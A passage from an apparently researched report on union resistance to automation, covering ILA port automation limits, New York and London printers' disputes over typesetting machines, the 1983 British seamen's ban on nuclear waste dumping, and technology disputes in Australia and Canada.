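The limits are also deliberately temporary. Both bans apply only "during the term" of the contract, whereas the negotiators wrote that the formula for raising new workers' wages would continue in "subsequent Master Contracts." American employers must normally keep to existing terms while they bargain over new ones, so terminals would not automate immediately in October 2030. But once talks reached a genuine deadlock, employers could try to impose their final offer, and the union could rely only on its power to strike to prevent it.

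### The first test, in Norfolk

The Port of Virginia was already rebuilding a terminal in Norfolk with semi-automated yard cranes when the contract took effect. The port puts the cost at $650 million and expects to finish in mid-2027. In August 2025 the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority and its chief executive, alleging that the port was installing the cranes without the notice and consultation the contract required. The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency at Virginia* covered the complaint.

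The dispute exposed a weakness in the union's coverage. Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions, so the authority has a separate operating company, Virginia International Terminals, which is a member of USMX. The authority argued that this company was the employer and that the authority itself did not have to recognize the contract. According to Chirls in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*, Judge Jamar Walker dismissed the suit in February 2026, largely on technical grounds, and left the union free to file again.

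Chirls writes that the judge acknowledged the operator had installed the cranes without consulting the union. This was not a finding that the operator broke the contract, because a judge considering whether to dismiss a case normally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. No court has yet ruled on what the clauses require.

Under the contract, the ILA can call for an outside audit of new technology. If the audit shows that a terminal operator introduced the technology in violation of the procedure, the operator must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. A full year of violations would cost $3.65 million, less than 0.6% of the price of the Norfolk project. A strike is a more serious penalty. The contract generally prohibits strikes, but the ILA may withhold labor if an operator refuses to acknowledge its violation or defies a final ruling on a grievance. Dockworkers can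 therefore defend the technology clauses before 2030, but they must first establish that the employer broke them.

### Do the limits make ports slower?

Employers and many shippers say that resistance to automation keeps American ports inefficient. *Robots On the Loading Dock* reports that the highly automated Yangshan port in Shanghai moves more than 113 containers an hour between ship and dock, compared with about 25 in Oakland, California. These rates depend heavily on how many cranes work a ship at once, how large the ship is and how many containers it loads and unloads, so the gap can't be attributed to automation without accounting for those differences.

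The World Bank's ranking of container ports is no better as evidence. India Seatrade News reports that no North American port made the top 50 for 2023, with the Port of New York and New Jersey 99th and Savannah 398th. Even Los Angeles, which already had two automated terminals, missed the top 50. New York, which had semi-automated cranes, ranked far above Savannah, but two ports are too few to show that the cranes were the reason.

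Dennis Daggett, the ILA's executive vice president, raises the related objection in the ILA's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) that some of the automated ports in these comparisons mainly transfer containers from one ship to another. American ports also have to serve thousands of trucks a day, along with railroads and customs inspectors. The comparison is unfair, as he says, but he wrongly implies that nobody has looked more carefully.

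*The Future of Automated Ports* (2018), by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported that companies had expected automation to cut operating costs by 25–55% and raise productivity by 10–35%. In practice, operating costs fell by 15–35% and productivity fell by 7–15%. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, reviewed the evidence in *Container Port Automation* (2021) and concluded that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones.

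Automation can still appeal to employers despite these results, because a terminal that handles containers more slowly can make more money if it needs far fewer workers. Results also vary between terminals, and McKinsey's figures are averages from a period when many automated terminals were new, so later ones may do better. On balance, the evidence gives little support to the claim that the ILA's limits make ports slower, but it does suggest that the limits make ports more expensive to run.

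The best argument for the yard cranes is that they can stack containers more tightly, which matters at old urban ports with no room to expand. The union conceded this point by agreeing that terminals could use them to "densify and grow." The ILA also hasn't kept automation out in general. The Government Accountability Office found some automation at all ten of the largest American container ports, according to a 2024 report cited in California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement*.

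### Looking for allies abroad

The companies that run American terminals also run terminals around the world, so a strike on one coast stops only part of their business. In July 2023 Harold Daggett showed union delegates a video of driverless vehicles at Pier 400 in Los Angeles and called for dockworkers everywhere to fight such projects together. Two years later the ILA and foreign dockworkers' unions met in Lisbon and signed what the ILA's newsletter calls the "landmark Global Maritime Agreement."

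If dockworkers in Europe or South America refused to handle a company's ships because it was automating in New Jersey, the ILA would have much more leverage in 2030 than it had in 2024. American law would limit how the ILA could reciprocate, since refusing to handle a foreign employer's cargo to help strikers elsewhere can be an illegal secondary boycott. Foreign unions may also prefer to negotiate their own deals, as Rotterdam's dockworkers did in 2016 when they accepted automation in exchange for job guarantees.

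## Typographers and the machines that replaced them

Containers reduced the number of dockworkers a port needed, but ports still needed people to run the cranes. Newspaper typographers were in a weaker position because computers could eventually set type without them, and a strike costs an employer little if it can publish anyway. For decades, the printers' unions in New York and London could shut down a newspaper for months. New York's printers gave up that power in 1974 in exchange for lifetime jobs. London's printers still believed they had it in January 1986, when Rupert Murdoch's company replaced them in a weekend.

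### The Linotype settlement

The typographers had benefited from an earlier machine, the Linotype. In 1887 compositors still set type much as they had in the sixteenth century, picking out metal letters one at a time. A Linotype operator typed at a keyboard, and the machine cast each line of type from molten metal. One operator could do the work of four hand compositors, and by the start of 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the US and Canada.

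Barnett estimated that 7,500 machines did the work of 30,000 hand compositors, at four compositors per machine. He raised the figure to 45,000 because many offices ran two or three shifts, then lowered it to 36,000 because operators worked about eight hours a day, while compositors had worked ten. The union counted more than 10,000 machine operators, so even by this estimate, the net loss was at most about 26,000 jobs.

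The actual loss was much smaller. In 15 New York offices that had installed 293 machines by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, or by fewer than two per machine. A depression also put printers out of work in those years. But cheap typesetting encouraged publishers to print more pages, and after 1897 the growth in demand more than made up for the labor the machines saved.

The International Typographical Union decided to accept the machines in 1888, when fewer than 100 were in use. Its rule that printers must run them depended on members knowing how, so the locals agreed to lower pay for members who were learning, and several locals bought or rented machines for practice. The union also kept apprentices off the machines until the last weeks of their training, to save the new jobs for displaced hand compositors. Some members wanted to compete with the Linotype by accepting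 less for handwork. The union's president, William Prescott, told them in 1894 that they would need to cut their rates by 40 to 60%, and that at those rates they could earn a better living at almost any unskilled job.

By 1904, between 80 and 90% of the union's machine operators worked 48 hours a week or less. Their hourly pay in the ten largest cities was about 20% higher than hand compositors had earned in 1891, so they made roughly as much in eight hours as compositors had in ten. But older men who could not work fast enough on the keyboard left for small towns or other trades. Women made up about 15% of American printers and compositors in 1900, but only 5% of machine operators in 1904.

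Barnett found almost no direct opposition to the Linotype, but some New York publishers accepted the union's terms only after a fight. *Cold Type* (Hochwald, 1988) describes a long union boycott of Whitelaw Reid's *New York Tribune*. Reid also led the syndicate that controlled the machine's distribution. In 1892 he gave the union sole control of the machines and accepted higher pay scales, and the union called off the boycott. He may have needed reliable operators, or wanted peace with labor because he was running for vice president that year. The *New York Sun* did not give in until 1902, after a three-year strike and boycott.

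### Why the Linotype still needed printers

The union succeeded partly because it was strong and partly because employers needed skilled printers to run the Linotype. Employers in several cities tried using unskilled labor and gave up. Non-union offices, which were free to hire anyone, also chose printers. A Linotype's output depended on its operator, who needed nearly everything a hand compositor knew and had to apply it faster. The staffing rule therefore cost employers little, and Barnett concluded that its real merit was to give printers the chance to prove they were worth their wages.

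Stonecutters had no such advantage. The planer, a machine that smoothed building stone and cut moldings, did the work of seven or eight stonecutters on average. In 1896 the Chicago stonecutters' union won an agreement that planers would run only eight hours a day and that stonecutters would gradually replace the laborers who operated them. In 1898 the union made contractors employ two hand cutters for each planer. Its members then refused to work in any yard that used planers, and on June 1, 1899, every planer in Chicago stopped. The machines, worth more than $100,000, stood idle until after the building-trades strike of 1900.

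The union also had to keep out stone planed elsewhere, since planers were spreading rapidly in Indiana's limestone district. By 1915 about 1,000 planers were in use on building stone in the US, and machinery of all kinds had probably displaced half the stonecutters. A more accommodating policy might not have saved many of their jobs. Builders were turning to concrete and terra cotta, so cheaper stone did not increase work for stonecutters as cheaper typesetting had for printers.

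London's compositors largely kept out the typesetting machines that preceded the Linotype. These machines arranged ready-made letters, which someone had to sort for reuse after printing. According to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, they were economical only if youths or women did the sorting at low wages. The London Society of Compositors never allowed this, and London printers rarely used the machines, although some provincial newspapers did. The Linotype removed the need for sorting because printers could melt down the used lines of type, so the society could no longer keep machines out by refusing low-wage sorters.

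### Reproduction and punched tape

The union also protected its members' work through a practice called reproduction, and printers called the result "bogus." Advertisers often sent newspapers a ready-to-use mold or metal plate. Under the union's contracts, a newspaper could print from it at once, but its own printers later had to set the same advertisement again, check it and throw it away.

Reproduction let publishers use type from outside but kept them from saving any labor by doing so, just as the dockworkers' insistence on restacking pallets did at the pier. The US Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1953. The Taft-Hartley Act prohibited unions from making employers pay for work that nobody did, but the printers did reset the advertisements, even though the work was useless. Reproduction cost New York's newspaper owners $1.2 million a year in the early 1960s, according to *The Long Goodbye*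 (Sherman, 2012).

Punched tape was a more serious threat. A typist could record a story as holes in a paper tape, which would run a Linotype without anyone at its keyboard. News agencies could send the same tape to any number of newspapers, so a stock table typed once would not have to be typeset again at each paper. Computers made the tape more useful by working out where each line should end and which words to hyphenate, decisions that had needed a printer's judgment.

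Publishers had also found that they could print a newspaper without type. When the union threatened a strike in the late 1940s, New York's dailies practiced producing pages on Vari-Typers, machines like typewriters whose output they could photograph and turn into printing plates. Time's *Manhattan Project* reported that the *New York Times* spent an estimated $20,000 a week on the exercise, hired 350 typists and other extra staff, and printed a few hundred copies of a 48-page trial edition. Chicago's newspapers used this method to keep publishing through a printers' strike that lasted from November 1947 to September 1949.

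The New York publishers did not need to use their emergency plan and avoided a confrontation for another decade. Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, writes that the union's New York local, known as Big Six, had a virtual veto over automation there. Its power came from running the composing room as well as working in it, since even the foremen were union members. Management at the non-union *Los Angeles Times* could install typesetting computers as soon as they were worth buying.

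### The 1962–63 New York newspaper strike

In 1962 the New York publishers asked for the right to set stock and financial tables from news agency tape. Bertram Powers, the president of Big Six, wanted limits on the tape, a 35-hour week and a large raise. He also wanted the contracts of all ten newspaper unions to expire together. The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, negotiated five weeks before the others, and Powers resented having a weaker union set the pattern for his members.

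At 2 a.m. on December 8, 1962, Big Six struck the four newspapers that Powers considered financially sound. The owners of the other papers locked out their employees in solidarity, and seven city dailies stopped publishing. The union was then asking for a raise of $38 a week, and the publishers were offering $9.20.

Both sides had prepared for a long stoppage. Every paper except the *Daily News* had strike insurance. Printers elsewhere supported Big Six, voting 62,913 to 21,869 to contribute 3% of their earnings to the national strike fund. When the publishers hinted in January that they might resume without the printers, New York's unions sent 25,000 people to picket the *Times*. The employers' coalition split first, when Dorothy Schiff, the publisher of the *New York Post*, left the publishers' association and resumed publication on March 4.

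Theodore Kheel, a labor mediator working for the mayor, put together a settlement that month. The printers narrowly rejected it on March 17 and approved it a week later, as the New York Daily News (1963) reported when the paper resumed publication. A separate dispute with the photoengravers kept the papers closed until March 31, so the stoppage lasted 114 days.

Publishers won the right to use tape within strict limits. They could not lay off printers because of it, and they promised to share the savings. The printers also got a slightly shorter work week, the common expiry date and $12.63 more a week in pay and benefits.

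Big Six's main gain from the strike was control over how the tape was introduced. The pay gains alone did not justify the strike. Newspaper employees lost about $50 million in wages and benefits, or roughly $2,600 each. The printers' increase was only $3.43 a week more than the publishers had offered before the walkout, so recovering $2,600 would take nearly 15 years. Printers were better off than this average suggests because they drew generous strike pay, while members of some other unions got little or nothing.

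Four of the seven papers closed within about four years. The *Daily Mirror* closed first, in October 1963. The *Herald Tribune*, the *Journal-American* and the *World-Telegram & Sun* merged in 1966, and the combined paper closed the following May. The writer Tom Wolfe, who had worked at the *Herald Tribune*, blamed the union for all four closures.

The strike left the *Herald Tribune* selling 92,000 fewer copies a day when it reopened, with an annual payroll $1.26 million higher. It and the *Times* doubled their price to ten cents, and 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever* reports that many commuters who used to buy two papers now bought one. But several of the papers were already weak, and television was taking their advertising. Powers had not struck the *Mirror* because it was losing money. The strike probably hastened closures that were likely anyway,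 though the publishers' decision to lock out workers at the weakest papers also contributed.

### A veto that worked only in New York

In its next contract, in 1965, Big Six won an explicit veto over automation machinery, *Time* reported. Kheel called the veto "a confession of failure" by the publishers. The Newspaper Guild struck the *Times* that fall to get the same veto. After 25 days it settled for a promise that its members would not lose jurisdiction over jobs connected with new machines.

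The promise to share savings also gave the printers a way to keep machines out. Schiff spent weeks trying to install a typesetting computer at the *Post*, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. The union demanded half of the savings in wages, she refused to pay while the paper was in financial trouble, and the computer was removed. A 50% share doubles the time a machine takes to pay for itself. For example, a $300,000 computer that saves $200,000 a year in wages would recover its cost in 18 months, but an owner who kept only half the savings would need three years, and a struggling paper might not survive that long.

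By 1965 newspapers across the country had nearly 120 typesetting computers, so manufacturers could keep improving the machines without customers in New York. The veto delayed the machines' use there but did not slow their development. Each improvement also made it easier for a New York publisher to manage without printers, so the veto was losing its value even while the union was still using it to win contracts.

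### Lifetime jobs in exchange for computers

In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice and went to a printing trade show to see the latest typesetting equipment. Sherman reports that a salesman assured Powers the equipment could make union printers irrelevant. In May 1974 the *Daily News* printed two million copies a day without union printers.

Sherman says Big Six struck the paper, while Freeman describes a slowdown followed by an 18-day lockout. A May 7 photograph in Tamiment Library's *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out* (1974) supports Freeman's account. In either case, the printers had stopped working and the paper still came out.

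Big Six then negotiated an 11-year contract with the *News* and the *Times*. The publishers gained an unlimited right to automate. They could abolish old work rules, including reproduction, and ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained printers. In return, they guaranteed lifetime jobs to every regular printer and full-time substitute at the two papers. History of Information's *New York Times and NY Daily News Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts the number at 1,785, including 810 at the *Times*.

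The publishers would reduce the workforce through attrition. They offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire, which would have cost about $4.5 million if all 1,785 had accepted. Each printer also got a six-month paid "productivity leave." The leave temporarily absorbed some of the surplus labor without shortening the working week, a concession the publishers feared other unions would then demand. Members voted with white and black marbles, and Time's *New York Goes Modern* gives the result as 1,009 to 41 in favor.

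The publishers could print without the printers but still offered them lifetime jobs, partly because their cooperation was useful. The *News* had shown only that it could get through an emergency. The *Times* needed another four years to convert fully, and a hostile composing room could have made that very difficult. Powers agreed to a deal late, but while his members' consent was still useful to the publishers. The guarantee also cost less than it might seem, because most of the printers who walked out of the *Times* in 1962 were in their 40s, and by 1974 many were within ten or 15 years of retirement.

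The *Times* set its last issue by Linotype on July 2, 1978. Hochwald visited that month and found printers who had just taken an eight-week course on the new equipment, taught by people they scornfully called "typists." The paper already had too many printers for the work available. The room was now quiet and air-conditioned, but one printer told her, "it's not for us, it's for the machines." Editors were expected to start laying out whole pages on screen, which would eliminate most of the remaining skilled work.

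The publishers kept their promise. In 2012, 38 years after the agreement, one printer covered by the guarantee was still on the *Times* payroll. The West Coast dockworkers' first income guarantee, by comparison, lasted less than six years. But the printers' guarantee gave their union no say in how the newspapers used computers, and because the newspapers no longer hired printers, the union had no younger members to replace those who retired.

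Other newspaper workers copied the deal. The pressmen struck all three remaining New York dailies in August 1978 over staffing cuts. On the 65th day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978), they reached an outline agreement with the *Times* and the *News* that guaranteed the jobs of "regular" pressmen and let the publishers cut the workforce by attrition.

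### The end of the typographers' union

When Powers led the 1962 strike, the International Typographical Union had 113,000 members in 800 locals. Computers reduced both the number of members and the skill their work required. In *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, Wallace and Kalleberg (1982) traced this loss of skill from 1931 to 1978 and attributed it largely to publishers and printing firms that turned to computerized typesetting as their profit margins fell. The union had won control of the Linotype because a printer's training was useful in operating it, but working at a computer terminal took mostly typing skill.

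Other people already did typing, and much of the work went to reporters and clerical staff, who belonged to the Guild or to no union. *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017) describes how typesetting had moved out of the print shop altogether and onto the desks of office workers by the end of the century. The union could not organize all of these office workers.

A merger with the Guild would have put the typographers in the same union as the workers who had taken over their keyboard work. The two unions first discussed merging in 1976 and postponed it twice. In 1981, at the last stage before ratification, the typographers' executive board voted against it. Hochwald attributes the decision to a craft identity that went back to the nineteenth century, when printers defended their trade against women and anyone else who had not served an apprenticeship.

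At the end of 1986 the typographers merged into the much larger Communications Workers of America (CWA). The Guild joined the same union in the 1990s. Some typographical locals kept bargaining inside it. One in Detroit was among six unions that struck the city's two newspapers in 1995. Both papers kept publishing without the strikers and locked them out when they tried to return. The local still represented 130 compositors when it settled the long dispute, the CWA reported.

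Freeman argues that automation caused similar trouble for New York's other newspaper unions, because managers could now produce a paper even if most of their workers struck. The printers had given up their veto in exchange for lifetime jobs. Reporters, drivers and pressmen had relied on that veto to make their own strikes effective, but they had no part in the deal.

### The year without The Times

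British printers had a chance to learn from New York. The dealer Richard Ford Manuscripts lists a copy of a *New York Times* article on the 1974 agreement, apparently retyped in Britain, with a note recommending it as "compulsory reading" for newspaper workers. The national newspapers in and around London's Fleet Street depended on their printers at least as much as New York's had. Unions controlled hiring there through closed shops. The National Graphical Association, which represented the typesetters, insisted that only its members could type copy for publication, so a printer would have to retype a story even if a journalist had already typed it into a computer.

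In 1978, the Thomson Organisation, which owned *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*, wanted journalists and advertising staff to type directly into a computer system it had bought. It also wanted fewer workers and an end to unofficial stoppages, and it gave the unions until November 30 to agree. When they did not, it stopped publishing both papers.

The employer imposed this shutdown, but it tested the same leverage as a strike. Management expected the unions to give way once their members had no wages, but many of the printers found shifts at rival newspapers, which were printing extra copies for readers of *The Times*. The company could not publish in London without the printers, so it tried to produce a weekly edition in West Germany in April 1979. It abandoned the plan after one issue because of protests there.

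*The Times* returned on November 13, 1979, after a shutdown of almost a year that cost its owner, Thomson, roughly £40 million. The union won on the main issue: the company could bring in computer typesetting, but members of the National Graphical Association would do the typing. Thomson soon gave up on the papers and sold them to Murdoch in 1981.

### Wapping

Changes in labor law, more than changes in typesetting, then weakened the printers' position. Margaret Thatcher's government passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that restricted picketing and sympathy action and exposed unions to heavy damages. In 1983 Eddy Shah, who owned a group of free local newspapers in northwest England, used these laws against the National Graphical Association. The courts fined the union and seized its assets, and Shah continued to print with a non-union workforce.

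Murdoch's company, News International, equipped a new plant at Wapping, in London's docklands. He led the unions to believe it was for a new evening paper, the *London Post*. The company wanted flexible working, no closed shop and a ban on strikes. The electricians' union was willing to accept terms the printers would not, and it helped the company recruit the plant's workforce. The company offered between £2,000 and £30,000 to printers who gave up their jobs.

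On January 24, 1986, about 6,000 workers at Murdoch's four national newspapers went on strike. The company dismissed them immediately. It had taken legal advice that workers dismissed during a strike could not claim redundancy pay, and avoiding those payments saved it an estimated £40 million. The next evening, the company's plant at Wapping was printing the Sunday papers. Most of the journalists had moved there despite their union's instructions, and they typed their stories straight into the computer system.

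In 1979 the printers could have stopped the papers at any of several points, and by 1986 the company had found a way round each of them:

- Journalists did the typesetting.
- Members of the electricians' union ran the plant.
- Trucks from the haulage company TNT replaced the railways, whose unions the printers had expected to block deliveries.
- The police kept the gates open, making more than 1,200 arrests in the course of the dispute.

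The printers picketed for just over a year. By one widely repeated comparison, 670 people at Wapping did printing work that had taken 6,800 at the old plants, though these figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. The strikers also called for a public boycott of the papers, which had little effect. When one of their unions tried to stop distributors from handling the papers, the courts fined it and seized its funds. The strike collapsed on February 5, 1987. Some of the dismissed workers eventually received money but did not get their jobs back. Within about two years, nearly every other national newspaper was leaving Fleet Street and adopting similar methods with far fewer printers.

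### Settling early and holding out

The Linotype printers settled when fewer than 100 machines were in use, and won a staffing rule that lasted until 1974 at the largest New York papers. It is probably the most durable limit any American craft union has placed on a machine. The rule lasted partly because the union settled early, but also because printers were the best operators. If the union had settled equally early over computers, it might have won a similar rule for keyboards, but publishers would have had a strong reason to break it once reporters could type their own copy into the system.

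In 1979, London's typesetters won a rule that preserved their right to do work that had become unnecessary. It lasted a little over six years at *The Times*. Each improvement in the technology increased what their employer could save by getting rid of them. Staff at AI laboratories would face the same problem if they refused to work while AI systems could do a growing share of their jobs.

New York is harder to classify because Big Six held out for more than a decade and then settled. The delay kept printers at work and brought many of them closer to retirement, which made the eventual guarantee cheaper for the publishers. It also hurt some printers. Those whose papers closed in the 1960s got nothing from the 1974 agreement unless they had since found regular jobs at the *News* or the *Times*.

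New York in 1974 and London in 1986 seem to have turned out differently partly because of what the unions knew. The *Daily News* had already printed without its printers when Powers negotiated, so he knew how little time he had. Murdoch hid the purpose of his plant until he was ready to use it, and the London unions turned down his money while they still believed he could not publish without them.

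British law also let Murdoch dismiss all the strikers at once without redundancy pay, which made a strike cheaper for him than a settlement. American employers could permanently replace strikers, but they could not fire them for striking and then refuse ever to take them back. The New York publishers still had four years of conversion ahead of them, so they had good reason to pay for a settlement.

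## Union bans that led to public inquiries or law

Unlike the printers at Wapping, who were fighting one company over their own jobs, some unions have refused work hoping to change a whole country's practices, and governments have sometimes responded with an inquiry or a law. Such a law can be hostile to the union, as Taft-Hartley was to the musicians. But in 1983 British transport workers refused to help dump radioactive waste in the Atlantic, and a treaty now prohibits the practice.

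### The ship nobody would crew

Britain had dumped drums of radioactive waste at sea since 1949. The waste came from hospitals, laboratories, military sites and, increasingly, nuclear power plants. The 1972 London Dumping Convention banned the dumping of high-level waste but let governments license the dumping of less radioactive material. From 1978, Greenpeace sent boats every summer to obstruct the ships, which dumped their cargo anyway. *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea* (Parmentier, 1999), an insider's account, describes the 1982 operation as the largest ever, with four ships dumping 10,000 metric tons for several European countries.

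The treaty's members met in London in February 1983. Two small Pacific states, Kiribati and Nauru, wanted a complete ban, but amending the treaty required a two-thirds majority and a scientific or technical justification. Spain, where people living near the Atlantic dump site had been protesting, proposed that everyone stop dumping while experts reviewed the evidence for two years. This was a non-binding resolution, so it needed only a simple majority. It passed by 19 votes to six, with five abstentions. *Radwaste Disposal and the Global Ocean Dumping Convention* (Ringius, 1992) reports that Britain immediately indicated it would ignore the vote. Britain planned to dump 3,500 metric tons that summer.

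Greenpeace then approached the National Union of Seamen. The seamen worried mainly about their own safety when handling the waste, and in March they passed a resolution in favor of ending the dumping. In April the transport workers' union and two rail unions agreed to help. The unions could stop the waste before it left port. Britain, Belgium and Switzerland had chartered a ship with a hole in its hull, through which the crew could drop drums out of reach of Greenpeace, which had been trying to stop them as they went over the side. In June the seamen refused to crew the ship. The transport workers and train drivers told their members not to move the waste, and transport unions in Belgium and Switzerland also boycotted it.

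The government did not give way at first. On July 18 a minister, John MacGregor, told Parliament that there was "no scientific justification" for withdrawing the license he had issued, according to Hansard (1983), the official record. Ten days later another minister, William Waldegrave, said that the February resolution had no legal force and that there was a "clear national interest in ensuring that difficulties are overcome" (Hansard, 1983). The archive catalogs *Jenkin letter to Jopling* (Jenkin, 1983), a declassified letter of August 2 between two cabinet members, as a "strategy for tackling trade union blockage." The unions expected the government to use the armed forces, but at the end of August all three governments cancelled the operation.

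The unions' refusal is the best explanation for this decision. Two things had changed since the previous summer, the treaty members' vote and the union ban, and ministers had said publicly that the treaty vote would not stop them. According to Ringius, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of British unions, also condemned the dumping, by 7.15 million votes to 2.76 million. He dates this vote to September, after the government had given up, so it can only have made the dumping harder to resume.

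Neither side in the seamen's ban suffered the kind of losses that had pushed the record companies and the New York publishers into a settlement. The drums could stay in storage, so the government lost little by waiting, and dumping took place only once a year, so hardly any seamen lost wages by refusing.

### From a union ban to a treaty

On December 5, 1983, the environment secretary, Patrick Jenkin, offered the TUC an independent review of the evidence by someone "authoritative and acceptable to them" (Hansard, 1983). An international review was already under way, so the government needed a second one mainly to satisfy the unions. Its chairman, the marine biologist Fred Holliday, would report to the TUC as well as to ministers (Hansard, 1984). The government also agreed not to authorize dumping during Holliday's review.

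Holliday's team published its report in December 1984. It found no evidence of harm to people or the environment, and thought the official models might overestimate the risk. But it saw some uncertainty about long-term natural processes, and recommended that Britain not resume dumping until the international reviews were complete. The government accepted this (Hansard 1984). The unions' refusal, which began with one summer's cargo, had by then lasted through a second summer and now had official approval, although their own review had not confirmed their fears.

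The international experts reported in 1985 that the risk to any individual from the Atlantic site was very low. They declined to recommend for or against dumping because they considered this partly a value judgment. Governments on both sides said the findings supported them. In September the governments voted 25 to six, with seven abstentions, to continue the suspension indefinitely. (Canada later changed its vote from no to yes, so Parmentier gives the result as 26 to five.) The resolution added political, economic and social questions to the scientific ones. It also required anyone who wanted to resume dumping to prove that it would do no harm, a proof that several delegations thought impossible. Britain warned that it might leave the treaty, but the seamen and the TUC repeated that they opposed any new dumping.

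Britain announced in 1988 that it would not resume dumping drums of waste at sea. The drums it had prepared in 1983 would go into a deep store on land, which it has still not built. The government insisted that sea disposal made "good sense" for some waste, and it kept the option open for large items from dismantled nuclear plants (Hansard, 1988).

The treaty's members finally voted for a permanent ban on November 12, 1993. The Los Angeles Times article *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans* reports that 37 countries voted in favor and none against, while Britain, France, Belgium, Russia and China abstained. The previous month, Greenpeace had put the subject back in the headlines by catching Russia discharging liquid nuclear waste into the Sea of Japan. The Independent reported that Britain had tried desperately to get an exemption. Britain had 100 days to opt out, but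 according to Down To Earth, it had accepted the ban by March 1994.

The ban has lasted. The London Convention's *Amendments to the Annexes to the Convention* (1993) require a scientific review every 25 years. As the first review approached, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, said in a statement reposted by Maritime Cyprus that no member had asked to resume dumping and that no deliberate dumping by members had been reported since the ban. Governments enforce the rule, so it does not depend on seamen's continued willingness to refuse.

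Most accounts of the treaty give others the credit. Ringius (1997), in *Environmental NGOs and Regime Change*, concludes that Greenpeace was decisive. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *Outlawing ocean dumping of nuclear waste* gives much of the credit to Jackson Davis, an American biologist who represented Nauru and had worked with the committee. Governments had also begun to abandon dumping before the seamen acted. The US Congress had imposed a two-year halt in 1982, Japan had shelved its plans, and Switzerland intended to stop in 1984.

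The unions made the 1983 resolution effective. If Britain had dumped its waste that summer, the voluntary suspension would have failed within six months, and France was planning to join the next dumping operation. Because no country dumped waste, the governments that met in 1985 could extend an existing halt. Diplomats and campaigners then turned it into law over the next eight years, with support from the unions.

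### Australia's telephone technicians

In 1978 Australian telephone technicians refused work, mainly to protect their jobs and skills, and got a public inquiry. Telecom Australia, the state-owned telephone company, was introducing computer-controlled exchanges and wanted to move maintenance from individual exchanges to central ones. The technicians expected that a few people there would do the skilled work and the rest would be left with routine tasks or no job. Their union, the Australian Telecommunications Employees' Association, proposed a system that would keep more of the skilled work in local exchanges. When Telecom pressed ahead, the technicians imposed bans on maintenance work.

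A telephone network keeps running for a while without maintenance, but faults accumulate, and a company cannot do the repairs in advance. The Press' *Limited phoning* (1978) reported that by August 22 the Auckland exchange in New Zealand had only two working circuits to Australia and was accepting only urgent calls and "death calls." Six days later, it could not put calls through to Queensland or South Australia at all, and Telex services were deteriorating, according to The Press' *Aust, toll links failing* (1978). The accumulating faults gave the technicians more leverage each week, whereas the striking printers in Chicago had lost theirs once newspapers learned to publish without them.

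Under the settlement, Telecom agreed to try the union's system alongside its own before deciding how to maintain the network. Unions that bargain over a machine rarely win a test of their own design. The technicians could do so because, unlike most dockworkers faced with a container crane, they understood the equipment well enough to propose an alternative.

That December Malcolm Fraser's government appointed the Committee of Inquiry into Technological Change in Australia, under Rupert Myers, head of the University of New South Wales. The dispute had shown how much disruption a quarrel over new equipment could cause, and it clearly contributed to the decision. But unemployment was also rising, and other governments were worried about computers too. Simon Nora and Alain Minc had given the French president a famous report on the subject earlier that year. Australia might well have held an inquiry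 without the technicians' dispute, though perhaps not so soon.

The Myers committee reported in 1980. It generally favored new technology but wanted employers to give workers more notice and wanted better protection for people who lost their jobs. Fraser's government did not turn these ideas into law. Australian workers had to wait until 1984, when the national arbitration commission ruled in a test case brought by the unions that employers should notify workers of major changes, including new technology, and discuss the changes with them. It also ruled that redundant workers should get up to eight weeks' severance pay.

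Clauses based on that ruling still cover millions of Australian workers, so they qualify as durable governance. But they are limited, because employers have to consult only after making a definite decision, when it would usually be too late to propose a rival design like the technicians'. The technicians also deserve only a small part of the credit for the ruling, which came six years after the dispute, under a different government and through a separate case.

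The unions kept little influence at Telecom itself. Painter's *Telecom workers vote for industrial campaign* reports that in the early 1990s the company announced 4,400 job cuts without first consulting its unions.

### The Canadian postal code boycott

The Canadian Union of Postal Workers tried to stop machine sorting of mail by asking the public to leave postal codes off their letters. Canada had introduced the codes between 1971 and 1974 so that machines could sort the mail. Clerks had needed to memorize where thousands of addresses belonged, but operators at coding desks only had to type the six characters on the envelope, and the post office initially meant to pay them less. University of Toronto Libraries' *CUPW Boycott the postal code button* dates one of the union's bilingual campaign buttons to 1972, and the campaign continued into the mid-1970s.

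This was not quite a labor-led moratorium, because it relied on customers leaving postal codes off their mail. The tactic suited a union with few other options. Reynolds argues in *The Struggle Continues* that the bargaining system set up for postal workers in 1967 kept them from negotiating over technological change at all. Members could not lawfully strike over the machines during a contract, but nobody could punish customers for omitting the code.

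The boycott was weak because customers had little reason to join it. Sorters who refused to use the machine risked being disciplined, but they had jobs to defend. Customers who omitted the code gained nothing and might get slower mail, and companies that sent large mailings had strong reasons to use it. The post office finished introducing the code, and Canadians still use it.

Strikes won protections that the boycott could not. The Canadian Encyclopedia credits "long, bitter strikes" in 1974 and 1975 with major protections against the effects of technological change. The 1975 strike lasted 42 days, according to Labour 150, a timeline of Canadian labor history, and ended in a contract with job security and a clause protecting workers from the machines' adverse effects. The boycott had made mechanization a public issue and may have helped unite the members, but it did not win over the public.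 Public Safety Canada (1977) found that opinion during the 1975 strike was "definitively against the union." People generally believed that paying postal workers one cent more than the government had offered would wreck its program against inflation, and even small businesses badly hurt by the strike sympathized with the postmaster general. Politicians reported remarkably little pressure to end the strike, although Christmas was approaching.

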